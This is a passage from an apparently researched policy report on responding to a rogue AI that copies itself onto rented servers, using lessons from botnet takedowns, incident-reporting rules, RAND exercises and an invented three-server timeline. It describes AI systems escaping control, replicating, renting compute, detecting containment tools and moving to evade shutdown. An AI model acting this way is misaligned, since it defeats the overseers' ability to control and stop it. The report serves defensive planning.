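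*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), a study for the ministry, compared infections in members' networks with those in other Dutch networks and abroad. It found the evidence inconclusive on whether AbuseHUB had sped up the clean-up. Dutch providers already had some of the cleanest networks in the world, so they had little room to rise in the rankings, and their clean-up had begun to accelerate before AbuseHUB started operating. Members did improve faster than non-members, whose share of Dutch infections rose from about 20 percent in 2010 to 39 percent. But this may be because providers that join such a scheme already take infections more seriously.

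Members clearly received better data, but they didn't always act on it. To avoid false alarms, providers at first acted only when two independent sources had reported the same customer. An infected machine typically had less than a one percent chance of appearing in two sources at once, so under this rule more than 90 percent of the reports led to no clean-up.

A hosting company that waited for a second report about a suspicious AI server could make the same mistake, and would have less time to correct it. Van Eeten and colleagues wrote that infection data is useless for clean-up after a few weeks. If an AI system kept renting new servers, a report could be out of date within a day.

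Many of AbuseHUB's sources also work only for malware that someone has already studied. *Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to notice unfamiliar threats, called "observe-pursue-counter". Observatories around the internet would record how much data anonymised addresses exchange and with which other addresses. Software would learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. Investigators would then uncover the real addresses behind the suspicious traffic and act against those machines. In one set of real traffic, this kind of analysis found a regular spike in which 75 addresses contacted the same 10, a pattern typical of a botnet's control servers.

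Kepner and colleagues estimated that storing these records would cost at least $15 million a year for the whole internet, leaving out video, and only $12,500 for a large government network. These figures cover storage alone, and the sensors, computing and staff would presumably cost much more. A government, a non-profit organisation or private companies could run the system.

The proposal is a feasibility study that doesn't test the whole system, and resolving the serious privacy concerns is outside its scope. For investigators to use the records, someone would have to be able to reverse the anonymisation, and that person could see who communicates with whom across much of the internet.

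The method doesn't require a sample of the attacker's software, which is an advantage against a new AI system. But a copied model on a rented server may produce much the same traffic as an ordinary customer's AI work. Even a very accurate monitor would also raise many false alarms. Kepner and colleagues put the number of devices on the internet at about 20 billion, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million each day would raise 20,000 false alarms a day. They argue that defenders can accept more false alarms when the response does little harm. By that logic, an alarm could justify phoning a server's owner but not wiping the server.

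### Shutting down servers and models

Police took months to get into Emotet's main servers, but a hosting company can disconnect a customer's machine within minutes of deciding to. A standing procedure would mainly speed up the decision. The company could agree in advance on who can make the decision at night, what evidence that person needs, and how to disconnect a server while preserving the contents of its memory and disk, which could lead investigators to other copies of the AI.

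A developer also needs a current list of everywhere each of its models is running. Such a list would probably have kept OpenAI from missing one version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack when it first shut them down.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, makes similar recommendations. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. It recommends that developers decide in advance how staff should escalate a suspected case, practise this regularly, and prepare containment measures that work quickly. It also recommends that governments and companies share more information, including about where computing resources are. Knowing those locations could help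 investigators look for a copied model.

The evidence that such procedures save time is mostly indirect. Team Cymru got networks to block Emotet's relays in about two weeks, partly because it already knew many of the people it had to persuade. Microsoft says its Statutory Automated Disruption programme helps speed up the removal of malicious domains and servers, but it gave no figures.

Large cloud companies already have staff on call, so they could probably add such a procedure at little cost. A hosting company with three employees may have nobody to answer the phone at night. An AI system looking for somewhere to run could end up with that kind of host, either by choice or because larger companies had turned it away.

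### Draft orders and incident reports

Courts have decided on Microsoft's applications within one to three days, so prosecutors could probably save more time on their own paperwork than in court. The FBI's affidavits on Emotet and Qakbot relied on the same rule and made much the same arguments about how infected computers met its conditions. Prosecutors could draft those arguments now for a case involving an AI system, leaving blanks for the facts. The draft would take some time to write and would need regular updates as the technology and the law changed. Each country would need a separate draft, and a judge would still need evidence about particular machines.

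Prosecutors can't fill those gaps until somebody tells them about the incident. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe several rules on how quickly AI developers must report one:

| Rule | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
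| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| The same EU code | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect a year later, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

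A developer can meet these deadlines only once it knows about the incident. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline would have saved about three of the almost four weeks that OpenAI took to tell the Australian government, but none of the roughly eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the access. The rules apply to developers, who may not know about a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's server. The hosting company would be more likely to notice it.

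Governments also need the power to act on a report. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could help with a model running on its developer's servers, but a recall wouldn't stop a copy that had escaped.

China has gone further in including AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and describe what to do before, during and after an incident. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

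### Tested tools and last resorts

Police and security companies could also prepare software that finds a copied model on a compromised machine, stops it and saves the evidence. They could test it on published models in an isolated network like the one researchers used for the AI worm. The software might look for the model's weights in memory or for unexplained work on the graphics processor. It couldn't rely on file names, because the self-copying agents set up each copy differently.

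The botnet cases give some reason to think such preparation would be useful. CrowdStrike's method against Sality resembled one that had worked against another botnet twelve years earlier, although the company still had to learn Sality's protocol. But an AI containment tool would need updating as new models were released, so its owners would have to pay for maintenance every year, even if nobody used it. The tool could also fail if the AI system detected it and moved.

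Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do if such tools failed and an AI threatened human survival. Vermeer looked for measures that could work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help, and examined three.

One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. Data centre walls might protect the computers inside, while the power grid that people depend on could fail. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

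Another option is to shut down the internet. One way would be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate them, nine of which are headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

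Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed, while others would search for the rogue system and delete it. He considers these tools speculative, partly because people could lose control of them too. They would also raise the legal problem of the Emotet file on a much larger scale, since they would change software on computers everywhere without approval from a court in each country.

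He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His paper deliberately leaves out smaller, local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he expects to work better than a nuclear pulse when defenders know where the AI is running.

### Contact lists, exercises and triggers

European police already have a standing group for planning joint actions, the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce (J-CAT), which brings together cybercrime officers from several countries at Europol's headquarters in The Hague. J-CAT provided strategic oversight for the June 2026 action against StealC and Amadey, while Europol's cybercrime centre supplied intelligence and technical analysis and Eurojust gave legal support, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down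 StealC and Amadey Infostealers*.

It is hard to tell how much difference J-CAT made, because so many other organisations worked on the same action. But officers who already work together don't have to find out whom to call in each country. The main cost is presumably their salaries, and they can work on ordinary cybercrime until an AI emergency comes. They would also need contacts at AI developers and data centres, since those companies would control most of the machines.

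Exercises can show what is missing from such a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four that RAND ran in 2025. The participants, mainly current and former officials and policy researchers, played the president's senior national security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

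In the first part, the participants couldn't agree on a response because they didn't know who was responsible. They thought the United States might have to prepare for war if it was China, but they wanted China's immediate help to stop the spread if it was a rogue AI. They therefore asked for a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, probably with help from AI companies, where most of the experts work.

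They also wanted to shut down particular systems instead of everything at once, but doubted the government could. It would need to know which robots and control systems were in use and have arrangements with the companies that made and ran them. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since a shutdown command might not work on a compromised system.

Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation from its 10 to 16 participants, so running more would take little effort. They are limited as evidence, though, because they show only what experienced people wanted in an invented crisis, and nobody tested whether those measures would have worked.

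A plan also needs a trigger for action. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Several laws and codes already mention loss of control, but officials have no shared idea of what the term means in practice, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do after it happens.

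One attempt to fill this gap is the five-level warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 0 is normal operation, Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Such a scale can be hard to apply. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and ended in another company's systems, so officials who called it a test result would have rated it too low. It might be better to base the trigger on what a system has reached, such as a computer its developer doesn't own, than on how the system was being used at the time.

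### Which steps AI could shorten

Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes the malware analysis that the company says AI cut from hours or days to minutes. Its investigators used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in several ways:

- They set up an agent to work out what each function in the malware did.
- They had Copilot write a program that decrypted hidden text and extracted the malware's settings.
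- They used it to find the addresses of control servers in the code.
- They wrote software with its help to check that those servers were active.

The company is describing its own product, and it published no measurements. But the claim is plausible, because this kind of work is largely reading code and investigators can check many of the results. For example, if the AI names the wrong server, the last step should reveal the error before anyone blocks an innocent company.

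Faster analysis doesn't always lead to an earlier takedown. If AI had cut the Dutch team's mapping of Emotet from nine months to one, the team would only have waited longer for the main servers to leave Russia. AI might have shortened the four months between the servers' move and the takedown, when police had to examine the new servers, break in and prepare the replacement file.

The potential gain is larger for a system on rented computers, because investigators have to go through many records quickly. AI could compare customer accounts across hosting companies, translate requests for legal assistance, fill in draft applications and sort victims by urgency. People would still have to check the facts in anything that went to a judge. AI also can't make a company answer a request or give the police legal authority in another country.

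### Mistaken shutdowns and misused powers

Some customers of hosting companies test other companies' security, and their tests can closely resemble an attack. If staff cut off the wrong customer, they might interrupt a hospital's software or ruin a long computation. A competitor, a criminal or an AI system could also make a fake report by phoning an emergency line and pretending to be the police.

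A hosting company can reduce the damage from a mistaken shutdown by pausing the server instead of deleting it, calling the customer immediately and restoring the service if the alarm was false. Contact lists should also include a way to verify callers. Networks that blocked Emotet's relays without a court order risked having to pay damages, and a hosting company that faces the same risk may still prefer to wait. A law could protect companies that act in good faith and compensate the customers they wrongly cut off.

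Emergency powers carry a different risk, because a government could use them against people it dislikes. An official who can disconnect any server by claiming it runs a dangerous AI could also disconnect a newspaper's servers. In two of the RAND exercises, participants discussing shutdown switches raised concerns about security and civil rights. The security concern is justified, because anyone who took over a central switch, including a rogue AI, could turn off the systems the switch was meant to protect.

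Lawmakers could limit such a power in several ways, most of which already exist in botnet cases:

- **A narrow trigger.** Officials could act only on evidence that a particular server was running an AI system that was attacking other computers, and only if nobody responsible for it would stop it.
- **An expiry date.** The order could lapse after perhaps 48 hours unless a judge extended it. American botnet warrants last at most 14 days, and Dutch hacking orders last up to four weeks.
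- **Later review.** The owner could challenge the order in court afterwards, much as defendants can after a restraining order like the one Microsoft obtained.

These limits help only if judges enforce them. Expiry dates mean little when renewal is routine, and Newman asked for a fourth Emotet warrant. A later hearing also comes too late for a small business that has already lost its customers. The strongest protection is probably the narrow trigger, because it excludes most people's servers from the start.

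Whether lawmakers would grant these powers is also uncertain. In early 2025, for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. The experts were not very optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical over three rounds. Events in the summer of 2026 may have changed some of their minds.

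Finally, defenders could prepare for the wrong threat. A procedure for rented servers would do little against a worm on thousands of office computers, and software that recognises today's models might miss next year's. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that are useful against many kinds of threat. Participants in the RAND exercises suggested protecting critical infrastructure better and planning how to isolate compromised data centres, because both would help regardless of who was behind an attack. Contact lists and victim warnings are also useful against ordinary botnets, whereas specialised containment software is a riskier investment.

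### A hypothetical case: three rented servers

The following case is invented. An AI agent is running copies of an open-weight model on three rented servers, at hosting companies A, B and C in three EU countries. A hospital notices that the server at company A is trying stolen passwords on its network. The timetable depends on these assumptions:

- Each server's records lead only to the next server.
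- The copies together rent one new server a day, each at a different company, starting 12 hours after the alarm.
- All the companies cooperate but use the full time the law allows.
- With the measures in place, the threat to the hospital counts as an emergency, so the EU's eight-hour deadline applies. Without them, police use ordinary orders with a ten-day deadline.

| Time after the alarm | Without the measures | With the measures |
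|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The hospital emails company A's complaints address | The hospital calls company A's emergency line |
| 1 hour | Nobody has read the email | Company A disconnects the server and saves its memory and disk |
| 2 hours | Nobody has read the email | Company A tells police that the server copied the model to company B, and a prosecutor completes a draft order |
| 10 hours | Nobody has read the email | Company B disconnects its server and points police to company C |
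| 18 hours | Nobody has read the email | Company C disconnects its server and reports a fourth one, rented six hours earlier |
| 26 hours | Company A has read the email and switched off its server | The fourth company disconnects the last copy |
| Day 2 | Police order company A to hand over its records | Investigators check payment records for copies they have missed |
| Day 12 | Company A answers, and police send an order to company B | |
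| Day 22 | Company B answers and disconnects its server | |
| Day 32 | Company C does the same, but 32 newer servers are running | |

The measures let police catch up by cutting each step from ten days to eight hours. A new server appears every 24 hours, so without the measures ten more would appear during each step. The emergency line saves about a day, and the shorter legal deadline accounts for nearly all the rest. Police couldn't use that deadline if the agent were only stealing office workers' passwords, and would depend on companies answering voluntarily.

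The slow version is probably too pessimistic. Payment records could reveal several servers at once, and companies often answer before a deadline. The agent might also run out of money unless it was earning or stealing more, because at $1 to $2 an hour each, the servers would have cost it about $14,000 to $27,000 by day 32.

The fast version may be too optimistic, because if the copies checked on each other, the disconnection at company A could prompt the others to move. Police would then have to choose between stopping the attack on the hospital at once and waiting about 25 more hours to disconnect all four servers together. They could reduce the harm by asking company A to block only the traffic to the hospital, although the agent might notice that too.

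The fast version also fails if company C ignores the order. Police would then have to ask other networks to block its server, which took about two weeks to arrange for Emotet. An agreement made in advance might cut that to a day. But the copy would keep running behind the block, and could resume its activity if it found a way around it.
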